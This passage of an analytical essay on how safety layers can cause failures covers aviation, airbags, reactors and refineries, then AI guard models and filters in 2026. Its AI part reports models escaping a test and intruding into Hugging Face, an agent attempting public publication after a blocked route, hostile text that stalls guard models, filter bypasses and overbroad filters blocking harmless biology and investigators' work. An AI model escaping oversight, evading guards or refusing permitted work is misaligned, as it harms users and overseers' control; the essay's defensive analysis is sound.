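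The controller and TCAS each gave an instruction that would have worked alone, but together the instructions led to a collision that killed 71 people. This is the kind of interaction Perrow described, except that people had already noticed it. When the aircraft collided, EUROCONTROL was preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), whose first case was a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The bulletin came out that month and told crews to follow TCAS. Two Japan Airlines jets had also nearly collided near Yaizu in January 2001 after one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS.

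Engineers improved the software too. A later version is better at reversing a command when the other aircraft moves the wrong way, and according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010), it would probably have prevented the Überlingen collision.

Attempts to reduce false alarms can also make TCAS less useful. On 29 January 2025 an airliner approaching Washington collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft (AVweb, *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable*). TCAS didn't cause the collision, but it failed to prevent it. It warned the airliner's crew about 20 seconds beforehand but didn't command them to climb or descend. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that TCAS gives a descending aircraft no commands below 900 feet, because its designers wanted to limit nuisance alerts near the ground.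 In a simulation of the accident with a newer system, lowering that limit to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90 percent.

### Airbags

A frontal airbag has to inflate so fast that it can kill someone too close to it, especially a child in the front seat. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated such deaths individually, and its *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2007) confirms 284 up to July 2007: 180 children, 91 drivers and 13 adult passengers. NHTSA also estimates that airbags had saved 28,244 lives by the start of 2009, or about a hundred for each confirmed death.

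The number of people killed by airbags is a count, but the number saved is a statistical estimate, because nobody can identify most of the people who would have died without them. Even so, the estimate would have to be about a hundred times too high for airbags to have killed more people than they saved.

Children in the front seat fared much worse than adults. According to NHTSA, airbags had saved an estimated 1,664 people by November 1996, only 164 of them passengers, and passenger airbags had killed 31 children. Most of those 164 were presumably adults, so a child in the front seat was probably safer without an airbag. Early airbags were forceful enough to kill some children partly because they had to protect adults who weren't wearing seat belts. About 60 percent of the drivers they saved were unbelted.

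NHTSA then changed its crash test so that manufacturers could fit gentler airbags. A child in the front seat was about 45 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash with these airbags than with the first generation. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) presents the episode as a model for correcting later problems.

The agency could correct the design because Americans have so many car crashes that a fault shows up within a few years. An airbag is also a fairly simple device that acts on one car at a time. Its record is strong evidence against the view that safeguards usually backfire, but we can infer little from it about the systems that worried Perrow most, where serious accidents are rare and a new safeguard can affect many other parts.

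### Reactors since Three Mile Island

American power reactors had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in their first 500 or so reactor-years and none in the roughly 4,500 since. This is weaker evidence of a large improvement than it seems, because even if the risk had never changed, a single accident in 5,000 reactor-years would have had a one-in-ten chance of falling in the first 500.

The NRC therefore also studies near-accidents. For each serious event, its analysts calculate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given the safeguards that were still working. They call the event a *precursor* if that chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

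One of the worst was the fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975. A worker was using a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame set fire to the sealing material. The fire spread along the cables and disabled several emergency cooling systems, because cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. As at Chernobyl, the accident began with a test of a safety feature.

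Significant precursors became much rarer after the early 1980s. The most recent one in NRC reports up to the early 2020s was discovered in 2002 at Davis-Besse, where acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid and left only a thin inner lining. Lesser precursors have also become rarer. Unplanned shutdowns, many of them triggered needlessly by protective equipment, fell from several per reactor per year in the mid-1980s to fewer than one.

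The NRC's records of common-cause failures are also fairly reassuring. For many kinds of equipment, only a few percent of failures have a cause that also disables a backup, and these events have become rarer since the 1980s. Like the two pumps that shared one failure in ten, equipment with a backup that sometimes fails from the same cause is less reliable than equipment with an independent backup, but still far more reliable than equipment with none.

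After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry added instruments, procedures, training and reviews, and both near-accidents and unnecessary shutdowns became rarer. If added safeguards generally made complex plants more dangerous, we would expect the opposite. But the plants also changed in other ways, such as better management and maintenance, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from the new safeguards, or whether a few of them did harm.

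The precursor calculations also include only interactions that analysts know about, while Perrow's theory concerns the ones nobody has thought of. The American data contain no event like the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima in Japan, which flooded most of the plant's backup generators at once. A common cause on that scale may be too rare to appear in several decades of records from one country, even if it accounts for much of the risk.

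### Wolf's refineries

A proper test of Perrow's theory requires measuring the complexity of many similar plants before looking at their accidents. Frederick Wolf did this for American refineries in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). He scored their complexity from the design of their processes and compared the scores with their accident records, which mainly covered releases of hazardous material. The more complex refineries had more accidents.

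In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997. He found that a refinery's reliability was related to its available resources, which he linked to coupling. A relationship this strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred samples.

Wolf's results support Perrow's theory, but "validated" is too strong. A refinery with twice as much equipment has twice as many pipes and valves that can leak, so it should have about twice as many releases even if its parts never affected each other. Accidents would have to rise faster than the amount of equipment to show that interactions matter. In addition, most releases are ordinary leaks, whereas Perrow's theory is about small failures that combine in unforeseen ways.

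The results also provide little evidence about safeguards, because a refinery may be complex because it makes many products rather than because it has many alarms and relief valves. A better test of Perrow and Sagan's argument would compare refineries that make the same products with the same equipment but have different numbers of safeguards.

### The high reliability school

A group at the University of California, Berkeley instead studied hazardous organisations that seemed to have few accidents. According to Sagan's description, reprinted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*, they believed that well-designed organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties". They thought redundancy was one of the main ways to do this.

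Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). The ships had spare equipment and sailors who could do each other's jobs, but the most important redundancy was in decision-making. While an aircraft was landing, people at several posts listened to the same conversations and watched for anything unusual, and even a junior sailor could call off the landing. La Porte and Consolini described a similar practice among air traffic controllers in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991). When a controller got very busy, colleagues gathered round to help keep watch.

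Sagan would expect these extra watchers to pay less attention because others are watching too. They may have stayed alert because they could see one another and knew that a missed warning might kill a shipmate. The experiments on pairs of checkers are consistent with this, since people slacked off less when they expected someone to look at their individual results.

But the Berkeley group chose organisations because they had good records, so its research doesn't show how much redundancy organisations with bad records had. If carriers with many accidents also had spare equipment and several people listening in, redundancy would not explain the difference in their records.

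Dulac and colleagues raised the more basic objection that these organisations were safe because they were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. On a carrier in peacetime, officers can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini had written that people in such organisations know almost everything technical about their work, but by Perrow's definition nobody can know a complex system that well.

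Dulac and colleagues also doubted that the organisations were unusually safe. Roberts had called an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed disastrously tens of thousands of times and had not. They replied that almost any hazardous business could pass this test, because it could in theory fail at any second. Accident rates would be a better measure, and by that measure landing on a carrier is fairly dangerous compared with many other high-risk activities.

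They suspected that carriers would do worse in war, when safety has to compete with the mission, but they chose weak examples. One was the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the *Vincennes*, but that ship was a cruiser. The other was the grounding of the carrier *Enterprise*, but its best-known groundings happened off California in peacetime. The fire on the carrier *Forrestal* is a much better example. On 29 July 1967, during the Vietnam War, a rocket on one of the aircraft on its deck fired by accident and hit another, and the fire and exploding bombs killed 134 men.

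The *Forrestal* fire also makes it hard to call a carrier loosely coupled. Fuel, bombs and aircraft are close together on the deck, and a fire there spreads within minutes. Officers have slack when they decide whether an aircraft should land, but much less once something is burning. A carrier is loosely coupled in some ways and tightly coupled in others, so a single label for the whole ship hides where accidents can spread. Dulac and colleagues are more convincing about air traffic control, where distance and time keep most mistakes from spreading.

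### Can anyone test the theory?

If researchers can call a safe system simple after seeing its record, no safe system can count as evidence against Perrow's theory. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, quotes a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred how complex some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. He wanted others to test the scheme on new systems with stricter definitions, as Wolf later tried to do.

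Leveson and colleagues also compared Perrow's chart of industries with their accident records. Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining and manufacturing ranked lower, but mines, refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents.

Perrow has a partial answer, because he predicted only system accidents, which he thought were rare. Roof falls in mines, for example, don't count against him. But the test must then use only system accidents, and whoever decides which accidents qualify must not know which answer would help the theory.

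Perrow's theory is hard to test against the accident record because its terms are vague. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow had not defined complexity and coupling well enough for anyone to measure them, and that his theory explained only a very small class of accidents. Hopkins later disputed that even Three Mile Island belonged in that class, because he thought better management could have prevented it. Nobody had made sure that other plants learned from a similar incident at Davis-Besse in 1977.

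Hopkins is right about the definitions. His point about Three Mile Island is less decisive, since someone can find an ignored warning after almost any accident. Perrow would ask how many similar warnings managers had received that year, and whether they could have told in advance which one mattered.

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange about Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. In his reply, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, La Porte objected that his group had described how some organisations work and had never promised that good management would prevent every accident. Perrow welcomed the book, and Sagan argued that both sides had to pay more attention to power and conflicting interests inside organisations.

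If La Porte's group made no such promise, the two sides disagree less than it appears. One says that accidents in some systems are rare but inevitable, the other says that good organisations can make them rarer, and both could be right. They also read the same evidence differently. Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's near-misses could show either how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked.

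Both positions are hard to refute. Perrow can explain decades without an accident by saying that not enough time has passed, and the high reliability school can explain an accident by saying that the organisation had stopped doing what made it reliable. To make their claims testable, both sides would have to name in advance the systems they mean and the accident rates they expect.

### Eighty years without an accidental detonation

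No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in about 80 years. If accidental detonations happen at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of none in N years is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3, so if nothing has happened in N years, the true rate is probably no higher than 3/N (the *rule of three*). For 80 years, the limit is 3/80 a year, or about one detonation every 27 years.

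| True average rate | Expected number in 80 years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 years | 8 | 0.03% |
| One every 27 years | 3 | 5% |
| One every 50 years | 1.6 | 20% |
| One every 100 years | 0.8 | 45% |
| One every 1,000 years | 0.08 | 92% |

The record practically rules out an average of one accidental detonation every ten years, but it can't distinguish one a century from one every thousand years. That difference matters enormously to anyone deciding whether to keep the weapons. Perrow said only that such an accident would happen sooner or later, which is compatible with every row of the table from 27 years down.

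The rate has not been constant, either. There were more weapons in the 1980s than now, and the risk per weapon was probably higher in the 1960s, when armed bombers flew every day. The present rate may therefore be well below the limit, but we can't tell how far below from the 80-year record.

We can also estimate the risk per accident instead of per year. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, the chance of an explosion in such an accident was probably below about 9 percent. That limit is too low, because in some of the early accidents the nuclear core wasn't in the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible.

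Confirming the 1968 standard of one in a million from experience would take about three million accidents without an explosion, so engineers rely instead on the weapons' design and on tests of their parts. The design and tests are good reasons to think the true chance is far below 9 percent, but they depend on the engineers having thought of every way an accident could set off a bomb.

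## What can be done instead of adding another layer?

Perrow thought that attempts to make complex, tightly coupled systems safer would also make them more complex, and so could never fully succeed. Dulac and colleagues replied that he had considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system, loosen its coupling, make an error physically impossible or limit the damage. Many of these changes leave fewer parts to fail, so Perrow's argument doesn't apply to them.

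Dulac and colleagues overstated this a little. According to the Ohio University *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow thought redesign could make reactors somewhat safer, and he cited air traffic control as a complex system that people had managed to simplify. Dulac and colleagues also called redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive approaches to safety, but they cited Leveson's own textbook rather than accident rates. They were still right that if some improvements make a system simpler, the complexity added by backups is not enough to show that accidents are inevitable.

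### Five alternatives

Trevor Kletz, who worked for the British chemical company ICI, made the best-known case for removing hazards. He called a 1977 lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" (AIChE, 2012). Three years earlier, a cloud of hot cyclohexane had escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and exploded, killing 28 people. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that plants like this one held a lot of liquid because each pass through the process converted only a little of it, so the rest had to be recirculated. In *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, Murphy and Ackroyd (2024) blame a badly engineered bypass for the leak, but say the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less liquid.

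In December 1984, a leak of methyl isocyanate gas at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The gas was an intermediate, which the plant made in one step and used up in a later one. The plant had a water curtain to catch escaping gas, but the water didn't reach high enough. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* repeats Kletz's argument that storing the gas was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the gas as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of such intermediates.

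Kletz also gives an example of simplifying. If a tank for a non-flammable liquid is made of translucent plastic, the operator can see the level and may not need a gauge, which could give a false reading.

Air traffic control loosens coupling by keeping aircraft far apart. It also reserves different parts of the sky for different kinds of aircraft, so a mistake by a private pilot is less likely to affect an airliner.

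Some designs make an error physically impossible. Waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with sulphuric acid, but someone may add too much. If they use carbon dioxide instead, Kletz writes, nobody can overdose the water, because the excess gas doesn't dissolve.

The DuPont family designed its nineteenth-century gunpowder mills in Delaware to limit the damage from explosions. Each mill had thick stone walls on three sides, a thin wooden roof, and a thin wooden front wall facing the river. When the powder exploded, the debris flew into the water and the stone protected the neighbouring mills. The builders didn't need to foresee what would set off the powder. Perrow noted that modern chemical plants are too large, and too close to cities, to copy this design easily.

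Kletz distinguishes inherent safety, such as using a material that can't burn and so needs no fire insulation, from passive safety, which works without anyone switching it on. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, as the liner at Fermi 1 did.

### Perrow's answer

Perrow accepted that people could improve many dangerous systems, but he thought some should not exist. He ranked technologies by how many people each could kill and how much replacing the technology would cost. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and to restrict some shipping and genetic research. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, mines and air traffic control. After the Fukushima accident, he still held in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) that some systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort".

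Perrow doubted that redesign could do enough for reactors, partly because the fuel in every design keeps producing heat for days after a shutdown. Kletz's work suggests a partial reply. Engineers can't remove this heat, but they can make cooling less dependent on pumps. At Three Mile Island the steam generators were only slightly higher than the core, and steam collected in loops in the pipes, so water couldn't circulate by convection. In newer layouts convection can carry away 25 percent of the heat produced at full power, about four times as much as the core gives off just after a shutdown. But convection needs water in the pipes, and at Three Mile Island much of the water had escaped.

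Perrow's case for abandoning nuclear power also depends on what would replace it. *Book Review* notes that he left out the harm from burning fossil fuels because it is spread widely and occurs in normal operation. But deaths from air pollution matter as much as deaths from accidents. If a country replaced its reactors with coal plants, it would probably lose more lives than it saved, whereas replacing them with wind or solar power might support his conclusion. Abandoning nuclear weapons raises a different problem, because a country that gives up its own still faces those of other countries.

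Perrow's later remedy was closer to Kletz's. Stockton's *Book Review* (2007) of Perrow's *The Next Catastrophe* describes his plan to "shrink the targets" by storing and shipping smaller amounts of hazardous material in any one place. One of Perrow's examples was chlorine, which travels through American cities in 90-ton tank cars. He thought the gas could endanger up to seven million people if it dispersed. According to American Scientist, he favoured smaller targets because he expected little from reforming organisations and regulators. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Risky business* objects that shrinking the targets requires the same political will that he thought was missing. Stockton sees some hope in the 2007 votes by both houses of Congress to let states regulate chemical plants more strictly, despite industry opposition.

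### What simpler designs cost

Dulac and colleagues admit that designers often choose complex, tightly coupled systems because they do more or work more efficiently. They think simpler designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals, but this depends on the goal. The navy could make carrier landings safer by letting only its most experienced pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but then it couldn't train anyone for war. Kletz describes a helium purifier containing carbon that could explode if the gas had too much oxygen in it. Silica gel, used in place of the carbon, can't burn but is less efficient.

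A simpler design can also move the danger elsewhere. Sending chlorine in smaller loads limits the size of the worst accident but requires more journeys, each of which risks a smaller accident. Removing a tank between two parts of a plant tightens the coupling between them, because a stoppage in one soon stops the other. A measure meant to limit harm may also cause it. In 1915 the passenger ship *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people, a few weeks after its owners had added lifeboats and rafts to an already unstable ship.

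Companies also keep adding layers for commercial reasons. Kletz describes a compact rotating device, called Higee, that could replace tall distillation columns and hold much less liquid. It worked and halved the cost of that equipment, but few companies bought it. The saving was small compared with the cost of a whole plant, and no project manager wanted to risk a delay by going first. An alarm or a shutdown valve is easier to approve because it doesn't change the rest of the design.

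### Judging a new safeguard

When a hazard can't be removed, a designer can still ask how a proposed safeguard might go wrong. IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for the automatic safety systems that shut down chemical plants and refineries. Its second edition is *Functional safety* (IEC, 2016), but the first (IEC, 2003) already required designers to settle many such questions before building anything.

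A safeguard shouldn't depend on the system it protects. If a plant uses the same sensor to control pressure and to detect when it is dangerous, a single fault can both create the danger and hide it. The standard forbids such sharing unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

Designers must also consider what happens when the safeguard acts wrongly. The standard requires them to specify the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate", the rate of false shutdowns they will accept. They must also identify actions that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several units venting to the same flare at once. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, explains that the second edition requires a spurious trip limit for each safety function. False shutdowns can make a plant less safe because operators lose trust in the system and bypass it, and because people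 make mistakes when restarting. But the standard doesn't say how to calculate the rate, and Ye says engineers often ignore the requirement.

People may need to override a safeguard that is wrong. The standard normally requires a manual stop that works independently of the automatic logic, and the designers must specify how staff will cancel any bypass afterwards. Once the system has made the plant safe, the plant must normally stay in that state until someone resets the system. MCAS, by contrast, kept starting again on its own. But people also override safeguards that are right, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut the injection, so the designer has to judge whether the person or the device is more likely to be wrong.

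Testing matters most for parts that usually do nothing. Downer describes a backup slide in the Boeing 737's rudder control that was needed so rarely that it could fail without anyone noticing. In 1995 the FAA warned that this could leave the aircraft one further failure away from disaster for long periods. The standard requires designers to set a testing interval and advises them to make the test unlikely to cause a dangerous failure, a risk illustrated by the closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island.

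Finally, a new safeguard may allow an old one to be removed. Kletz wanted to eliminate all unnecessary equipment, partly because many accidents happen while people are building or maintaining it. Hospitals removed sources of error when they cut useless alarms, as did NORAD when it took the missile counts out of its line checks. Before an old device is removed, someone should find out what it has been preventing, since its purpose may not be obvious.

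### One tank, five designs

Suppose a plant stores 100 tonnes of a toxic intermediate in a tank with a relief valve that vents safely to a scrubber. The owner can add an automatic shutdown that cuts off the flow into the tank when its sensors detect high pressure, or remove the tank and pipe the intermediate straight to the next step. The numbers below are invented, apart from quantities close to those in Kletz's Bhopal comparison:

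- The pressure rises dangerously once in 10 years, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. The tank therefore bursts once in 1,000 years.
- Each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and causes a false shutdown once in 10 years. Staff test the sensors every year and repair known faults in three days.
- One sensor fault in ten affects all the sensors at once.
- If dirt has blocked the relief valve, there is a one-in-ten chance that it has blinded all the sensors too.
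- One restart in 1,000 after a false shutdown goes wrong and empties the tank.

If each sensor causes f false shutdowns a year, a share β of the faults is common to all sensors, and repairs take t years, Ye's formulas give these rates:

- one sensor: f
- two sensors, and either can act: 2f
- three sensors, and two must agree: 6(1 − β)²f²t + βf

The last formula gives about 0.01 false shutdowns a year, or one a century. With three sensors, the chance that the shutdown fails when the relief valve has failed is r = 0.101, mostly because of the dirt, and false shutdowns cause s = 0.00001 accidents a year. If nobody grows careless, the general test above gives a total risk of 0.001 × 0.101 + 0.00001 releases a year, or about one release in 9,000 years.

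| Design | False shutdowns | Whole tank released | Average release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve only | None | Once in 1,000 years | 100 kg a year |
| Shutdown with one sensor | Once in 10 years | Once in 4,800 years | 21 kg a year |
| Two sensors, and either can act | Once in 5 years | Once in 3,300 years | 30 kg a year |
| Three sensors, and two must agree | Once in about 100 years | Once in 9,000 years | 11 kg a year |
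| No tank, with 5 kg in a pipe that leaks once in 10 years | None | Impossible | 0.5 kg a year |

Any of the shutdown systems is better than none, but two sensors that can each trigger a shutdown alone are worse than one. The second sensor doubles the number of risky restarts and adds little protection against dirt blocking the sensors. Even with three sensors, most of the remaining risk comes from dirt, so a different kind of sensor that dirt can't block would help more than a fourth identical one.

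Removing the tank looks far better than any shutdown system, even though the pipe leaks a hundred times as often as the original tank bursts, but it also means that each half of the plant has to stop when the other does. If each half stops five times a year, removing the tank adds ten restarts a year. At the same error rate, one of these would cause an accident every century. That hardly matters if the accident spills only what is in the pipe, but if it released 10 tonnes of another chemical, these restarts would release an average of 100 kg a year, as much as the original tank.

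A smaller tank might be the best compromise. With a 5-tonne tank and the three-sensor shutdown, the average release would be about 0.6 kg a year, nearly as low as with no tank, and the plant could still keep running through short stoppages. The worst release would be 5 tonnes instead of 5 kg, so the owner would need to know whether a cloud of that size could reach the nearest houses.

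## Can filters and monitors on AI systems create new failures?

The owner of the tank could remove most of the danger by storing less of the chemical. An AI developer rarely has such an easy choice, because the same knowledge helps one user break into a computer and another defend it. Developers therefore surround a model with several layers of safeguards, and in 2026 some of these layers caused new problems. Filters blocked a company investigating a break-in, and researchers found a way to stall the models that check an AI system's actions. In one test, people who had to approve each action let most of the dangerous ones through.

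### The layers around a model

A developer first trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Filters then check what users send to the model and what it sends back. Many of these filters are *guard models*, separate AI models that inspect another model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and allow or block them. An *agent*, an AI system that runs commands, edits files or browses the web for its user, also needs its actions checked by a guard model, a person or both.

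| Layer | When it fails to act | When it acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The model helps with something harmful | The model refuses a harmless request |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | A harmful request or answer gets through | The user gets no answer, or one from a weaker model |
| Guard model that approves actions | The agent does damage | The agent stops, or tries another and possibly riskier route |
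| Human approval | Someone approves a dangerous action | Someone rejects a useful action |

Anthropic built a guard of this kind for Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, and edit those in the user's project, without a check. The guard checks almost everything else, such as commands to the operating system. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons about the action before making a final decision.

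Anthropic tried the guard on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then a second look | 0.4% | 17% |

An action is blocked only if both checks flag it. By these figures, the second check cancels about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also lets through about 11 percent of the dangerous actions that the quick check had stopped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

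A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. If no user is present, the program ends, so a few wrong blocks in a row could stop a job that someone left running overnight.

An agent's workaround may also be worse than its first attempt. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to a private drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. The guard stopped it. The upload had failed because of an ordinary fault, not a block, but a mistaken block could push an agent towards the same kind of workaround.

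### A guard in the path of every action

If a guard has to approve each action, the agent can't continue until the guard answers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that an outsider can exploit this by putting hostile text into material that agents read, such as web pages and files. The text made guards reason for longer than usual before deciding. Guards built on eight leading models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

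The researchers also tested four complete agent systems. The longest delays were 18 times the normal time for an agent that operates a desktop computer, 36 times for a programming agent, 131 times for a web agent and 148 times for a group of cooperating agents. At 148 times, a check that normally takes two seconds would take almost five minutes.

Simpler filters are much harder to stall this way, because matching a list of forbidden words takes about the same time whatever the text means. But they miss dangers that depend on context, so developers turned to guards that reason. A guard also has to judge actions that may result from instructions hidden in a web page, so designers often let it read the page, though such thorough checking makes it slow.

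When a company runs one guard for many agents, a single hostile document can delay agents that never opened it. Suppose ten agents share a guard that handles one check at a time and normally takes two seconds per check. If a hostile document makes one check take 63 times as long, the other nine agents may have to wait about two minutes.

The obvious remedy is a time limit, but the designer must then decide what happens when it expires. If the system lets the action through (*fails open*), anyone who can slow the guard down can also get past it. If the system blocks the action (*fails closed*), the same person can stop legitimate work. Zhou and colleagues found that limiting the guard's output only traded one of these problems for the other. Filters that screened the material beforehand missed the hostile text, and more capable guards sometimes took even longer.

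The better choice depends on the action. If p is the chance that an unchecked action is dangerous, H the harm it would do and B the cost of blocking a harmless one, failing open is better only if

pH < (1 − p)B

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, failing open (letting an action proceed when the guard fails) makes sense only when the possible harm is less than about 1,000 times as bad as an interruption. That would allow creating a temporary file but not deleting a customer database. The probability of danger is also higher than usual after a timeout, because an attacker may have caused it. A cautious design would therefore block irreversible actions after a timeout and let trivial ones continue.

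Designers can also give the guard less to read. Claude Code's guard, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files and web pages the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. Hostile text on a web page should therefore have less chance to slow the guard down, but Zhou and colleagues' four complete systems did not include Claude Code, so their results don't show whether it does. The guard also has less information for judging commands. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the guard can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

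### Blocking harmless requests

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 with filters that it had deliberately made too broad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a "safety margin", which blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The filters blocked almost all biology requests. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave the model 120 exam questions that June, and the filters blocked 43 of them. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 in virology, while an older Claude model answered all 120. The test was small and informal, but its results fit Anthropic's description.

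When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the system passes it to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. A mistaken block therefore does much less harm than a plain refusal would.

The filters have since improved. In August, a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that filters triggered 42 percent of the time on one benchmark with Fable 5, 5 percent with the later Opus 5, and never with OpenAI's model Sol. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considered equally strong.

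Most of these figures come from the developer, and a percentage reduction doesn't show how many harmless requests the filters still block. But if the retrained biology filter catches nearly as much real misuse as the old one, most of the original blocking in biology added little safety. The old filter did let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise one, but it hindered biologists, among others. Anthropic still advised against using the next version, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research and drug development, some of which protects people from the same diseases that worry the filter's designers.

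In June, Anthropic found that the usual trade-off persisted in one set of computer security tests. Its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version, but it also refused more harmless ones.

Fable 5's filters became stricter that month too. Researchers at Amazon had got past them and used the model to find weaknesses in software. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic then added a filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more ordinary programming work. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same weaknesses, so the new filter probably prevented little harm directly. The filter may still have been worth adding, since the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Sagan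 saw similar political pressure behind the extra guards at nuclear plants.

### Blocking the investigators

A filter's mistake in blocking a request matters most when the user is trying to stop an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered an intruder in its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test.

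Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the incident from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. They used AI to finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and running the model on their own computers kept stolen passwords from leaving the company.

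Hugging Face did not report how long the blocks delayed its work or whether they let the intruder do more damage. It said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. The filters hindered protective work, but there is no evidence that they made this attack worse. A smaller company without the hardware to run a large model might have fared worse.

A filter's average error rate can hide this problem. A filter that wrongly blocks one in 250 ordinary requests may still block nearly everything an investigator sends, because that material looks like what the filter is meant to catch. Its mistakes then mostly affect defenders during an emergency.

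The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious files before they need them, and to keep a model of their own ready. Providers can also verify users in advance and loosen the filters for them, as Anthropic now does for some life scientists. Verification is probably the better long-term solution, though it would give attackers a reason to steal verified accounts.

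Some attackers try to provoke refusals so that an AI scanner stops inspecting their files, according to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026). A security team should therefore treat a refusal as a failed check and inspect the file another way.

### A security scanner as a way in

The tools that protect AI software can also let attackers reach it. Trivy, a free scanner made by Aqua Security, looks for weaknesses in other programs. On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish altered versions of it. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the altered versions stole passwords and keys from the computers they ran on while the scan appeared to finish normally. Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in but had missed some.

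LiteLLM is a software package that lets programs work with many different AI models. Its developers ran the Trivy scanner as a security check in their release process. On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the probable source of the compromise. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index that distributes the package, confirms that a LiteLLM credential had leaked through Trivy.

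Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed from upload to removal, whereas LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the index and gives a time for each step. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

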